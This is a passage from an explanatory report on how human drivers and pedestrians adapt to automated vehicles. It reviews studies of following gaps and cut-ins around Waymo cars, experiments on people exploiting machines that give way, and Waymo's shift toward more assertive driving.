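Speeds became more even on the M1 simulated by Papadoulis and colleagues because the human drivers were applying the same rule to different surroundings, which is a composition effect. The paper remarks that these drivers seemed to adapt to the platoons. A real driver, however, might get used to the short gaps in the next lane and start leaving shorter gaps everywhere.

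A review for Europe's national road authorities, CEDR's *Impacts of connected and automated vehicles*, warns that people may change how they drive when they interact with automated vehicles. A researcher could easily program such a change in the Intelligent Driver Model by lowering T, the time gap human drivers try to keep from the vehicle ahead, from 1.6 seconds to 1.4 as the automated share rises. It is harder to know whether 1.4 is the right number, whether people keep that gap only behind automated vehicles, and how long they take to adopt it.

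Machine learning does not remove this difficulty. The survey by Rahmani and colleagues describes simulators that replay recorded journeys, in which drivers cannot respond to a new vehicle. Other simulators learn to imitate recorded drivers. Their simulated drivers do respond, but with the habits people had at the time of the recording. Rahmani and colleagues point out that earlier surveys did not address whether such models remain valid when the researcher changes the situation, and raising the automated share from nearly zero to 50% changes it greatly.

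If drivers learn to cut in front of automated vehicles, companies may respond by making their vehicles more assertive, and drivers may then adjust again. To model this, researchers would need records of the same drivers and successive versions of the software over months or years, on roads where automated vehicles are common. They cannot get such records for a 50% share from today's streets. Antonakaki and colleagues accept that nobody can yet check their higher-share scenarios against real traffic.

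## Do people drive differently around automated vehicles?

In the last section's simulations, the simulated drivers behave the same way however many automated vehicles surround them. Real drivers often leave slightly shorter gaps behind automated vehicles than behind human-driven ones, but much of the difference seems to come from how the vehicle in front moves. There is better evidence that people change their behaviour when they pull out or merge in front of a vehicle marked as self-driving. Most of the studies are small, and none followed drivers for long.

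### Shorter gaps behind automated cars

Researchers at Texas A&M University tested nine drivers behind a lead car, using the university's automated Chevrolet Bolt. Each driver followed the lead car through five set patterns of speeding up and slowing down. The lead car drove one version of each pattern as an automated vehicle would and the other as a human driver would. *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues, 2019) found that people kept shorter headways behind the automated version. *Integration of automated vehicles in mixed traffic* (Mahdinia and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same trial and found that drivers' speed was about 19% less volatile behind the automated version, and their acceleration about 24% less volatile.

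Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026) report in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* that the drivers could not tell which version they were following. Trust in the machine therefore can't explain the shorter headways. The drivers were responding to the lead car's movements, as they would have with a very smooth human driver.

Recordings from ordinary traffic show a similar difference. In Waymo's data, people drove an average of 2.23 seconds behind automated vehicles and 2.38 seconds behind human drivers. *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (2023) combined recordings from Lyft's automated cars with federal recordings of human traffic. Headways behind the automated cars were shorter on average and varied less. The statistical model adjusted for road type, lane, time of day and data source,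 but it is hard to adjust fully for differences between recordings made in different places.

### Other explanations for the shorter gaps

Average headways can fall without any driver changing their habits. In *Beyond behavioural change* (2024), Jiao, Li and colleagues at Delft University of Technology used Lyft's data to look for other explanations. They sorted the recordings into comparable groups and ran simulations.

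The difference in headway may arise because the two kinds of pair were recorded in different conditions. Speed alone can change a headway. With the typical settings of the Intelligent Driver Model, a driver moving at 5 metres per second wants a gap of 10 metres, or 2 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the same driver wants 34 metres, or 1.7 seconds. If more of the human pairs were in slow traffic, their average headway would be longer even if everyone followed the same rule.

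Human drivers also vary more than automated ones. Two people may drive very differently, and one person may speed up and slow down for no obvious reason. The driver behind then keeps dropping back and catching up, which can make the gap between them longer on average and less steady.

Finally, automated vehicles typically drive differently from people. If one pulls away gently from a junction, the driver behind can easily keep up, so the gap stays smaller than it would behind a person who accelerates hard.

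Jiao and colleagues found that recording conditions, variability and driving style all contributed to the shorter headways. Variability and style produce composition effects, because the driver behind keeps the same habits but follows a different vehicle. Differences in recording conditions are not an effect of automated vehicles. Some drivers may also have changed their behaviour, but a shorter average headway is not enough to show that.

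Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, used 160 people in a driving simulator to set the rules for human drivers in simulated traffic. They kept those rules fixed and added automated vehicles with a desired headway of either 1 second (aggressive) or 3 seconds (cautious). As the automated share rose to 75%, the human-driven vehicles followed more closely and braked more gently. They changed lanes more often among the cautious automated vehicles, which left larger gaps to move into, and less often among the aggressive ones.

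By the definition used here, these changes are composition effects, because the rules for human drivers were the same at every share of automated vehicles. Saljoqi and colleagues call the changes behavioural adaptation, but acknowledge that they left out intentional changes due to trust or emotion.

### When a shorter gap is more dangerous

If both cars brake equally hard, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops in time with a headway of either 2.38 or 2.23 seconds. Losing 0.15 seconds of headway matters only if the driver takes between 2.23 and 2.38 seconds to react, perhaps because they were looking at a phone.

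The number of very short headways matters more for safety than the average headway, so less variation can offset a shorter average. Suppose headways follow a bell curve with an average of 2.4 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds. About 4% of them are under one second. If the average falls to 2.2 seconds and the standard deviation stays the same, the share rises to almost 7%. But if the standard deviation also falls to 0.6 seconds, the share is just over 2%. Real headways don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the same trade-off applies.

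A short gap is more dangerous when the car behind can't brake as hard as the one in front, especially at high speed. If an automated vehicle slows by 8 metres per second every second and the car behind manages only 6, the driver behind needs about 0.3 seconds of extra headway at 15 metres per second and about 0.6 at 30, so a headway that is safe on a city street may be too short on a freeway.

Crash records so far don't show that people hit Waymo's cars more often than they hit cars driven by other people. Following automated cars closely would be more worrying if drivers also began to follow human drivers that closely, because people drive less predictably.

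### The Delft test with a disguised car

Researchers can test whether people drive differently around automated vehicles by keeping the vehicle's driving the same and varying only what people believe about it. Soni, Reddy and colleagues did this in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022), using a quiet, straight road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands. Their "automated" vehicle was a Toyota Prius with a fake lidar sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on the side. The same professional driver drove it in every run. When the car was presented as automated, he held the bottom of the steering wheel so that his hands were harder to see.

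Eighteen men took part, using their own cars. After a practice run, each had three runs with the plain Prius and six with the disguised one. Every run had three stages:

- **Pulling out:** The participant waited by the road as the Prius approached at 40 kilometres per hour. He lowered his hand at the last moment when he would have pulled out in front of it. The time that the Prius still needed to reach him is his critical gap.
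- **Following:** He followed the Prius for about a minute at up to 60 kilometres per hour.
- **Overtaking:** The Prius slowed to 40, which prompted him to overtake.

The participants' critical gaps were significantly smaller when the Prius was disguised. They also left a shorter headway in front of it when they merged back after overtaking. But their headway when following it did not differ significantly, with about half keeping a longer headway behind the disguised car and half a shorter one.

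Before the last three disguised runs, the researchers told nine of the men that the vehicle avoided risks and could detect everything around it. This group's average critical gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. Their headway after overtaking was 1.3 seconds, compared with 1.7 in the runs without this information. Another eight men read that the vehicle could not always detect its surroundings, but this made no significant difference. Participants said they felt safe because a person in the car could take over.

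Soni and colleagues suggest that responsibility explains the pattern. A driver who pulls out or merges expects the vehicle behind to keep a safe distance, while a driver who is following has to keep that distance himself. People may therefore rely on an automated vehicle's reactions when it is behind them without feeling any safer when it is in front.

The result for following is weaker than it looks, though, because each GPS position could be wrong by 4 metres, or about a quarter of a second at 60 kilometres per hour, so the test could easily have missed a difference of 0.15 seconds. The critical gaps were also measured from hand signals, and the men might have been more careful if they had actually had to pull out. They all knew how to recognise the "automated" car because the researchers had shown them pictures of it, and most worked in science or engineering.

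### Merging and crossing on real roads

People also seem to merge closer in front of real automated vehicles. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) found 706 cases in Waymo's recordings of a driver moving into the lane just ahead of a Waymo car, and 3,172 of a driver doing so ahead of another human driver.

| | Ahead of a Waymo car | Ahead of a human driver |
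|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.6 metres | 9.6 metres |
| Gaps under 10 metres | 68% | 52% |
| Gaps under 5 metres | 9% | 14% |

The difference in median gap remained when the researchers compared only vehicles travelling at similar speeds, but the smallest gaps were less common ahead of Waymo's cars. In more than 90% of those cases, the two vehicles were not getting closer when the driver crossed into the lane, usually because the driver was going faster than the Waymo car. So the shorter gaps may not have been more dangerous. Drivers may have been taking advantage of the Waymo car's caution, which the next section covers, or may just have learnt that it slows smoothly and reliably.

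*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that drivers at junctions without signals behaved more consistently towards automated vehicles than towards each other. The automated vehicles kept larger safety margins, but their caution could surprise the people around them. Waymo's and Lyft's cars also behaved differently from each other, so people may not react to both in the same way.

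### Do people copy automated vehicles?

If people copied how automated vehicles drive, it would matter more than if they only responded differently to those vehicles, because a copied habit could affect their encounters with all vehicles. *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation* (De Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij, 2023), listed by SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, reports an experiment on this. People drove the same simulated route three times, with automated vehicles making up 0%, 50% and 100% of the traffic. The automated vehicles looked like any other car but followed more closely, reacted faster and kept strictly to the speed limit.

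As the share of automated vehicles rose, the participants drove more like them. The participants' median headway fell from 2.09 seconds to 1.70 and then 1.35. Their speed varied less and stayed closer to the limit, and they pulled away faster at traffic lights. De Zwart and colleagues call this social contagion, meaning that people pick up behaviour from those around them.

Two other simulator experiments make copying a less convincing explanation. Stange and colleagues ran one in which the automated vehicles kept long headways, as described by Saljoqi and colleagues. Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi ran the other, which Reddy and colleagues describe.

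| Experiment | Automated vehicles' headways, compared with simulated human drivers' | What happened to participants' headways |
|---|---|---|
| De Zwart and colleagues | Shorter | Fell from 2.09 to 1.35 seconds |
| Stange and colleagues | Longer | Fell |
| Aramrattana and colleagues, main highway | Longer | Rose from 3.0 to 3.5 seconds |
| Aramrattana and colleagues, slip roads | Longer | Fell from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds |

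If people simply copied the gaps around them, their headways should have risen in the last three rows, but they rose in only one. Steadier traffic may partly explain this, since it lets people follow more closely. The slip roads in Aramrattana and colleagues' experiment were also more congested, which may have pushed the vehicles closer together.

Some of the measured effects are also very small. In the study by Razmi Rad and colleagues mentioned in the last section, people driving beside a dedicated lane followed the car ahead more closely by 0.058 seconds, or about 1.6 metres at 100 kilometres per hour.

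### What a label changes

People's beliefs about automated vehicles can affect how closely they follow one they recognise. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, tested ten drivers behind an automated vehicle that was sometimes recognisable and sometimes not. The drivers followed it as they would a human-driven vehicle when they could not tell it was automated. When they could, those who believed in the technology followed more closely, sceptics kept further back, and drivers with no strong opinion did not change.

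A label could therefore make following distances shorter or longer, depending on public opinion. It might also change many individuals' driving while having little effect on the average. Soni and colleagues cite a highway simulator study by Fuest and colleagues in which marking the automated vehicles did not change how people drove.

Reddy and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a vehicle's appearance from that of its driving style. Each of their 47 participants drove a simulated route four times, once with each combination of automated or ordinary appearance and automated or human style. The researchers fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to each drive. Drivers' preferred gap in standing traffic was about 1.5 metres shorter when the vehicle ahead looked automated. Driving style had no significant effect on this gap.

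The paper's abstract also reports shorter time gaps behind automated vehicles, but the evidence for this is weak. The median gap was 0.45 seconds shorter when the vehicles both looked and drove like automated ones, but neither appearance nor driving style had a significant effect in the main statistical models. Even the standstill result did not appear in a simpler comparison of the four scenarios.

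The experiment also can't show whether people follow a smoothly driven vehicle more closely, because traffic used the automated driving style only earlier on the route. In the section where the researchers measured following, the car ahead differed only in appearance.

People who can't recognise automated vehicles can respond only to how those vehicles move, so they can't limit a new habit to them. If these people become careless, they are likely to be careless around everyone, which is the more harmful possibility in the earlier formula. Waymo's cars are easy to spot because of their sensors, but future private automated cars may not be.

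### An experiment that separates composition from adaptation

The clearest attempt to separate the two is *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, a study from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. In it, 63 people drove on a simulated motorway while wearing a virtual-reality headset. Each person did up to four drives of about eight minutes, in random order, with automated trucks making up about 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the other vehicles.

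The main measure was the share of following time that people spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. It fell from 28.5% at the lowest share of trucks to 18.1% at the highest. Many studies would have stopped there and concluded that people drive more cautiously among automated trucks. But the UNSW researchers also worked out whether each driver was behind a car or a truck. If *q* is the share of following time spent behind a truck, then

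time at short gaps = (1 − q) × short-gap rate behind cars + q × short-gap rate behind trucks

A change in *q* would reflect a change in the mix of vehicles, while a change in either of the two rates would mean that people had started to follow the same type of vehicle differently.

| Automated trucks among other vehicles | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following time spent behind a truck | 7.8% | 15.9% | 25.5% | 47.6% |
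| Time under 1.5 seconds, all following | 28.5% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Time under 1.5 seconds, behind a car | 29.4% | 31.0% | 29.9% | 24.6% |
| Time under 1.5 seconds, behind a truck | 16.0% | 15.6% | 10.7% | 11.7% |

People left longer gaps behind trucks, and they spent more time behind trucks when there were more of them. Neither rate changed significantly as the share of trucks rose. Once the researchers accounted for time spent behind trucks, the share had no detectable effect, so they attribute the whole fall to people spending more time behind trucks.

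The figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. Across drives with both types of vehicle ahead, people kept short gaps for 28.3% of the time they were behind cars and 13.2% of the time they were behind trucks. If those rates had stayed fixed, the rise in *q* would have cut the total by about 6 percentage points, but it fell by 10.4. The rest of the fall comes mostly from somewhat lower rates at the 80% share, which may be due to chance. So composition explains more than half of the fall. The experiment found no clear evidence of adaptation, but it can't rule out a small amount.

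The longer gaps did not lead to fewer near misses. The rate of rear-end conflicts was about the same at every share of trucks, because most conflicts happened when a driver closed in quickly on a slower vehicle near a junction. Drivers who usually keep a long gap can still do this.

It is also unclear whether people would leave longer gaps behind trucks on a real road. Earlier road studies found that drivers followed light trucks and vans more closely than cars. Distances tend to look shorter in a virtual-reality headset, which may have made people keep further back. Every truck in the experiment was automated, so the result could be due to size rather than automation. The method would still work if the gap behind trucks were shorter, but then more trucks would mean more time at short gaps.

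The experiment's dedicated-lane layouts, described in the last section, had no detectable effect on following gaps, rear-end conflicts, speed or travel time. The travel-time result is fairly informative, because differences of more than about 5 seconds on a 58-second stretch are unlikely. The safety results are less informative. Each driver saw only one layout, and the researchers had about half as many participants as the 116 they had calculated they needed, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

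Traffic models could give human drivers different settings for different vehicles ahead. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* does this by fitting the Intelligent Driver Model to real recordings, separately for different pairs of vehicles and traffic conditions. The UNSW results suggest that the vehicle ahead affects whether people follow closely more than it affects the gap they keep once they do. Drivers spent 39% of their time behind trucks at gaps under 3 seconds, compared with 56% behind cars. Once they were following closely, the typical gap was about 1.6 seconds behind either.

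### Large differences between drivers and short experiments

Differences between drivers were far larger than any effect of automated vehicles. In the UNSW experiment, differences between drivers accounted for 52% to 61% of the variation in the main driving measures, while the share of trucks, the lane layout and the order of the drives together explained no more than 10%. When drivers were following closely, their typical gap ranged from 1.0 second for a close follower to 2.4 seconds for a distant one. That 1.4-second range is about nine times the 0.15-second difference in Waymo's recordings.

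Most of the experiments compare each driver with themselves, so these differences don't invalidate the results. But nine or ten volunteers can't represent a population this varied, and the people most likely to tailgate may not sign up for a driving study.

Practice in a simulator can also change how people drive as much as the vehicle ahead does. At UNSW, average headways shortened by 0.13 seconds with each successive drive. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, the preferred standstill gap was more than 2 metres shorter on the second drive than on the first, a bigger change than the vehicle's appearance caused.

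Crashes in a simulator are also harmless. In the UNSW study, about 44% of the rear-end conflicts coincided with a recorded contact, a rate of roughly one contact every 60 kilometres. People crash far less often on real roads, so the participants were probably less careful or less able to judge distance than they would be there.

These results are hard to convert into a number of crashes. In De Zwart and colleagues' simulator, headways fell by about 19% as the automated share rose from zero to 50%, or about 0.4% for each percentage point. By the earlier calculation, the first robotaxis bring no net benefit if each such increase raises crashes among everyone else by 1.2%. To cancel the benefit, crashes would have to rise about three times as fast as headways fall. None of these studies measured how crashes change with headway, and the automated vehicles in that simulator followed much more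 closely than Waymo's cars do.

The UNSW sessions lasted about 65 minutes each, including the questionnaires, which is too short to show how people's driving changes over months. In that time, people might lose interest in automated vehicles and go back to their old habits, or they might grow bolder because nothing had gone wrong. In their 2026 survey, Rahmani and colleagues report that the long-term records needed to find out do not exist at scale.

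## Do people exploit machines that give way?

Drivers pull in closer in front of Waymo's cars than in front of human drivers, and some may do so because they expect the car to make room. If a machine always gives way, anyone who knows this can gain by never giving way to it. In laboratory games played for money, Americans take advantage of cooperative machines more often than of cooperative people. The evidence from driving is weaker, but aggressive drivers seem to take more risks around automated cars, while most other drivers change little. Waymo's crash record shows no sign so far that such behaviour injures many people.

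### The game of chicken

Two drivers approach a gap that only one can use. Each wants to go first, but if neither gives way they collide. Game theorists call this chicken. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, had people play it for the points below, each worth two US cents.

| Player's choice | Points if the other side gives way | Points if the other side goes |
|---|---|---|
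| Give way | 70 | 20 |
| Go | 100 | 0 |

A player who is sure that the other side will give way should go, and one who is sure that it will go should give way. In between, suppose the other side gives way with probability *y*. The average results are

points from giving way = 70y + 20(1 − y) = 20 + 50y

points from going = 100y

Going is the better choice once *y*, the chance that the other side gives way, is above 40%. But a real collision is much worse than scoring nothing. If a collision means losing 1,000 points, going is better only when *y* is above about 97%. A person should then wait if they expect the other side to give way 95% of the time, but go if they expect it 99% of the time. A machine that gives way only slightly more reliably than a human driver could therefore change people's behaviour.

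### Pedestrians at the crosswalk

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applied this reasoning to crosswalks and seems to have been the first to set it out fully for streets. In its model, a pedestrian gives way to a human driver but walks out in front of an automated car because, as Millard-Ball explains in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, the pedestrian knows that the car will obey the law and has no drunk or distracted driver.

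*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) focuses more on delay and city design than on crashes. If pedestrians can cross whenever they like, neighbourhoods may become better places to walk, but automated cars will be slow in busy districts. Millard-Ball imagined Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050. According to a summary from UC Santa Cruz, this slowness could hold back adoption. That would reduce the safety benefit even if nobody were hurt, because automated cars would replace fewer human drivers.

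The argument depends on people being able to recognise an automated car. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball acknowledged that this may be hard while such cars are still becoming common, so pedestrians may keep waiting until they are sure that a car has seen them. Waymo's cars are easier to recognise because they have conspicuous sensors.

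People must also trust the car to stop, and they must face no penalty for making it stop, such as a fine, an angry look from the other driver or a feeling of guilt. Finally, the car has to be able to stop. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that slows by 6 metres per second every second needs almost 19 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. It will probably hit someone who steps out 10 metres ahead, however cautious its software is.

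### Aggressive and defensive drivers

Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, tested whether some drivers are more likely than others to take advantage of automated vehicles. They used a questionnaire about aggressive habits to select 12 aggressive, 12 moderate and 12 defensive drivers. The drivers watched simulator videos and said what they would do. In four of the scenes, the video stopped before the other vehicle had shown whether it would give way.

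Aggressive drivers chose the riskier option more often when the other vehicle was automated, with an odds ratio of 2.64 (p = 0.04). At that ratio, an aggressive driver who pushed ahead of human drivers half the time would push ahead of automated cars about 73% of the time. Moderate and defensive drivers showed no significant difference. But a direct test found no significant difference between the three groups' responses (p = 0.34), so the experiment does not establish that only aggressive drivers take advantage of automated cars.

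In six other scenes, the participants followed a car. Both aggressive and moderate drivers were much more likely to want to overtake, change lanes or honk when that car was automated. But the automated cars made more cautious decisions than the human-driven ones, and these drivers said they felt more anxious and less comfortable behind them. The drivers may have been impatient rather than eager to exploit the cars' caution.

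*Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026), a later study from Penn State, put 36 people in a driving simulator where automated cars made up 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of traffic. The automated cars drove defensively. As their share rose, aggressive drivers took more risks when turning left and changing lanes. Moderate drivers took more risks only when changing lanes, and defensive drivers did not change significantly in either case.

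Risky turns could increase with the share of automated cars even if aggressive drivers became no bolder. A driver who always turned in front of automated cars and never in front of human drivers would make more risky turns as automated cars became more common. That driver treats machines differently, but the increase is a composition effect, caused by meeting more automated cars.

An earlier British experiment found less change. The Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) had people drive through a simulation of the Greenwich Peninsula in London, according to Traffic Technology Today. Most of them judged gaps as usual, whatever the share of automated cars. Nick Reed of TRL suggested that people found the automated cars hard to recognise or did not yet understand how they behaved. If so, they could not have played the game that Millard-Ball described.

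A few of TRL's drivers pulled into smaller gaps when more of the traffic was automated, but not necessarily gaps in front of automated cars. If people did this on real roads, it could be more dangerous than pulling out only in front of automated cars, because human drivers stop less reliably.

Being in a hurry may matter as well as temperament. Ma and Zhang describe a simulator experiment by Trende and colleagues in which drivers knew that automated cars drove defensively. The drivers merged into smaller gaps in front of these cars when they were under time pressure, but the difference was not significant when they weren't.

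### Caution in Wuhan

People who distrust automated cars may be more careful around them. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) surveyed 223 pedestrians and cyclists and 194 drivers in Wuhan, where driverless taxis operate. Pedestrians and cyclists gave slightly more cautious answers about automated vehicles in two of three situations, including crossing on a red light as a vehicle approached. The exception was hurrying across in front of queuing traffic just before the green signal ended. The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.45).

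Drivers also gave more cautious answers about automated vehicles, and for them the difference was significant (p = 0.04). About 80% of respondents said they would feel safer in an emergency with a human driver in control, so most lacked the trust that the chicken argument requires.

The survey is hard to interpret, though, because He and colleagues averaged only the answers from "moderately likely" to "very likely", leaving out everyone who was unlikely or only slightly likely to take the risk. The scores therefore show how likely the remaining respondents said they were to take the risk, but not how many of them there were.

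### Games played for money

Laboratory games can show how people act when trust and recognition are not in doubt. Karpus and colleagues told each player whether their partner was a person or an AI, then had them play a single round. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who chooses between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first player gets nothing. The Reciprocity game is similar, but the partner has clearly done the player a favour before the player makes the final choice. In the standard games, the AI cooperated at the same rates as people had.

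| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 43% | 22% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

Players expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a person, so distrust does not explain why they cooperated less with it. A wish to beat the machine does not explain it either. In Stag Hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner finishes ahead of that partner but earns less than by cooperating, and players in that game did not cooperate significantly less with the AI. People took advantage of the AI when they gained by it, and in the Reciprocity game they felt less guilty about it than those who exploited a person.

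In Chicken, going earned more on average than giving way, whether the partner was a person or a machine. Against a partner who gives way 69% of the time, going earns an average of 69 points and giving way earns 54.5. Many players therefore gave up money to be considerate or to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing, and fewer did so when their partner was a machine.

But Chicken, the game most like two cars approaching a junction, produced one of the weaker results. When Karpus and colleagues repeated it with 214 more people and different descriptions of the AI, more of them cooperated than before, which the researchers attributed partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the pandemic. The Trust result held up better, even when the AI was earning money for an institution. Trust is closer to meeting a robotaxi that has already stopped, because the second player knows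 that the first has cooperated.

The results also vary by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. As second players in the Trust game, the Japanese participants cooperated with an AI 56% of the time and with a person 66% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who exploited an AI in either game rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Pedestrians in Tokyo may therefore treat robotaxis differently from pedestrians in San Francisco.

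Players in these games risked losing at most about two dollars, whereas a driver who misjudges a robotaxi could be badly hurt.

### When pushing ahead becomes safe

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 150 pairs of people use the internet to drive small physical robotic cars towards each other along a single-lane road. Each pair did this ten times in a row. Participants earned up to $1.50 a round, depending on how quickly they reached the other end. Driving off the road to let the other car pass cut a car's speed by 75%.

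Some pairs had automatic braking, which stopped the car once before a collision. Others had automatic steering, which swerved the car off the road at the last moment. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| Assistance in both cars | One driver gave way, no messages | Drivers took turns, no messages | Drivers took turns, with messages |
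|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% of rounds | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

The payoffs explain why automatic steering had this effect. Let *b* be the reward for an uninterrupted drive, *c* the loss from swerving by choice and *c\** the loss when the car swerves automatically. Against a driver who gives way, going straight earns *b* and swerving earns *b* − *c*. Against a driver who goes straight, going straight earns *b* − *c\** and swerving earns *b* − *c*. If *c\** is no larger than *c*, going straight is never worse than swerving. Both drivers then keep going until both cars swerve automatically, and they earn less than if they had taken turns.

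These were assisted human drivers rather than people facing a driverless car, but a robotaxi that always gives way removes the same danger for the other driver. When Shirado and colleagues switched off automatic steering halfway through, the drivers did not go back to taking turns. If the same happened on real roads, people who had stopped giving way to robotaxis might also give way less to each other. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 120 pairs, found that physical cars encouraged cooperation more than virtual ones did, but automatic steering outweighed this benefit.

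One variation of the first experiment had a more encouraging result. When cars had both kinds of assistance, an automatic swerve took longer than a voluntary one, so *c\** was larger than *c*. Without messages, people gave way about as often as they did with automatic braking alone. The extra delay was enough to discourage them from pushing ahead, even though the system still prevented head-on crashes.

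### What happens on real streets

He and colleagues rode in Wuhan's driverless taxis for two weeks and recorded 367 cases of emergency braking. Their statistics imply that in about a third of these cases, the taxi was avoiding a vehicle that rushed at it. The researchers suggest that some drivers were aggressive towards the taxis. But they did not ride in ordinary taxis on the same roads, so they can't show that people treated the driverless ones worse.

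The recordings of drivers moving in ahead of Waymo's cars include a comparison with human drivers, but they don't show the drivers' motives. One participant in a Cornell University experiment, a self-described defensive driver, said that Waymo's cars in San Francisco would sometimes stop and face them at an intersection for up to 30 seconds. The participant usually ended up going first. The Waymo car lost time in these encounters even though the driver was hardly exploiting it.

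Waymo's cars are rarely in injury crashes at intersections or with pedestrians, so if people often push ahead of them, the cars mostly seem to handle this safely. But Waymo's figures would not include a crash in which a driver who had learned to push ahead of robotaxis hit someone else.

### More assertive cars

Waymo's cars have become less deferential. By June 2025, they had started rolling forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had almost cleared the road, according to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025). The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reported that December that Waymo said it had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) mentions abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. These are individual sightings, and Waymo told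 the Journal that it had not set out to make its cars bend the rules.

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, called the change "really necessary" for expanding in San Francisco, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. The company did not give bullying as its reason.

An assertive car deters people only if they believe it will go. But it should still brake if someone pulls out in front of it, and a driver who knows this can push ahead as before. Waymo can't make the threat fully believable without letting its cars hit people. It might do better to make drivers who push ahead lose time, as in the robot-car experiment, or to give the police video of dangerous cases.

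Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How do lane-keeping autonomous vehicles avoid being bullied*, designed a system that uses game theory to choose an autonomous car's speed when a driver tries to cut in. They tested it with human drivers of varying aggressiveness. A car that resists by changing only its speed presumably has to leave less room in front, which also gives it less room to brake if the driver cuts in anyway.

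An automated car that responds to what the other driver does may work better than one that always or never yields. The Cornell experiment in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested all three approaches on 50 drivers in virtual reality. Each driver met an automated car 12 times at intersections without signals. The responsive car decided when to go using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers.

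The drivers found the responsive car the least stressful and the car that never yielded the most stressful. They hesitated most with the "always-yield" car, which crept towards the intersection at a slow, constant speed instead of simply stopping. Some could not tell whether it was waiting for them, and one called it "pushy aggressive". Their hesitation is therefore better evidence against unclear signals than against giving way.

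Yang and colleagues based these findings on questionnaires and did not report whether drivers exploited any of the cars or whether the responsive car was safer. Outside traffic, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports a similar advantage for fair agents over selfish or altruistic ones.

### What assertiveness could cost

A rule against blocking other vehicles can make a car go when it should wait. Waymo designed its cars to avoid impeding buses, including school buses. But NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a car that had stopped for a school bus could treat itself as an obstruction and drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature existed before the problem appeared, and Waymo's explanation doesn't connect it to the wider change in driving style.

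Waymo's injury figures show no obvious harm from more assertive driving. The reduction in intersection injury crashes was the same after 271.3 million miles as after the first 56.7 million. The cars drove nearly all of those first miles before the reports of assertive driving. The reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes grew over that period, perhaps because cars that hesitate less surprise fewer of the people behind them. But Waymo also expanded to new areas and changed its software in other ways, so these totals can't isolate the effect of assertiveness.

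A more assertive car could have more crashes and still be safer than a human driver. If assertiveness doubled Waymo's crash rate, the rate would still be about a third below that of human drivers, based on the IIHS rates used earlier. But the first robotaxis would then prevent only about half as many crashes for each mile of human driving they replaced.

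## Can a few automated vehicles make everyone else's driving safer?

A few automated vehicles can make the traffic around them smoother, although people may also drive worse around them. In one set of experiments, a single car driven at a steady speed cut hard braking by about three-quarters or more in a ring of some twenty cars. In a second study, on a busy freeway, automated cars roughly halved the variance in speed among the traffic just behind them. Smoother traffic should mean fewer rear-end crashes, but neither study measured crashes. Both used partly automated cars with a person at the wheel, whereas Waymo's cars are driverless.

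### How a stop-and-go wave grows

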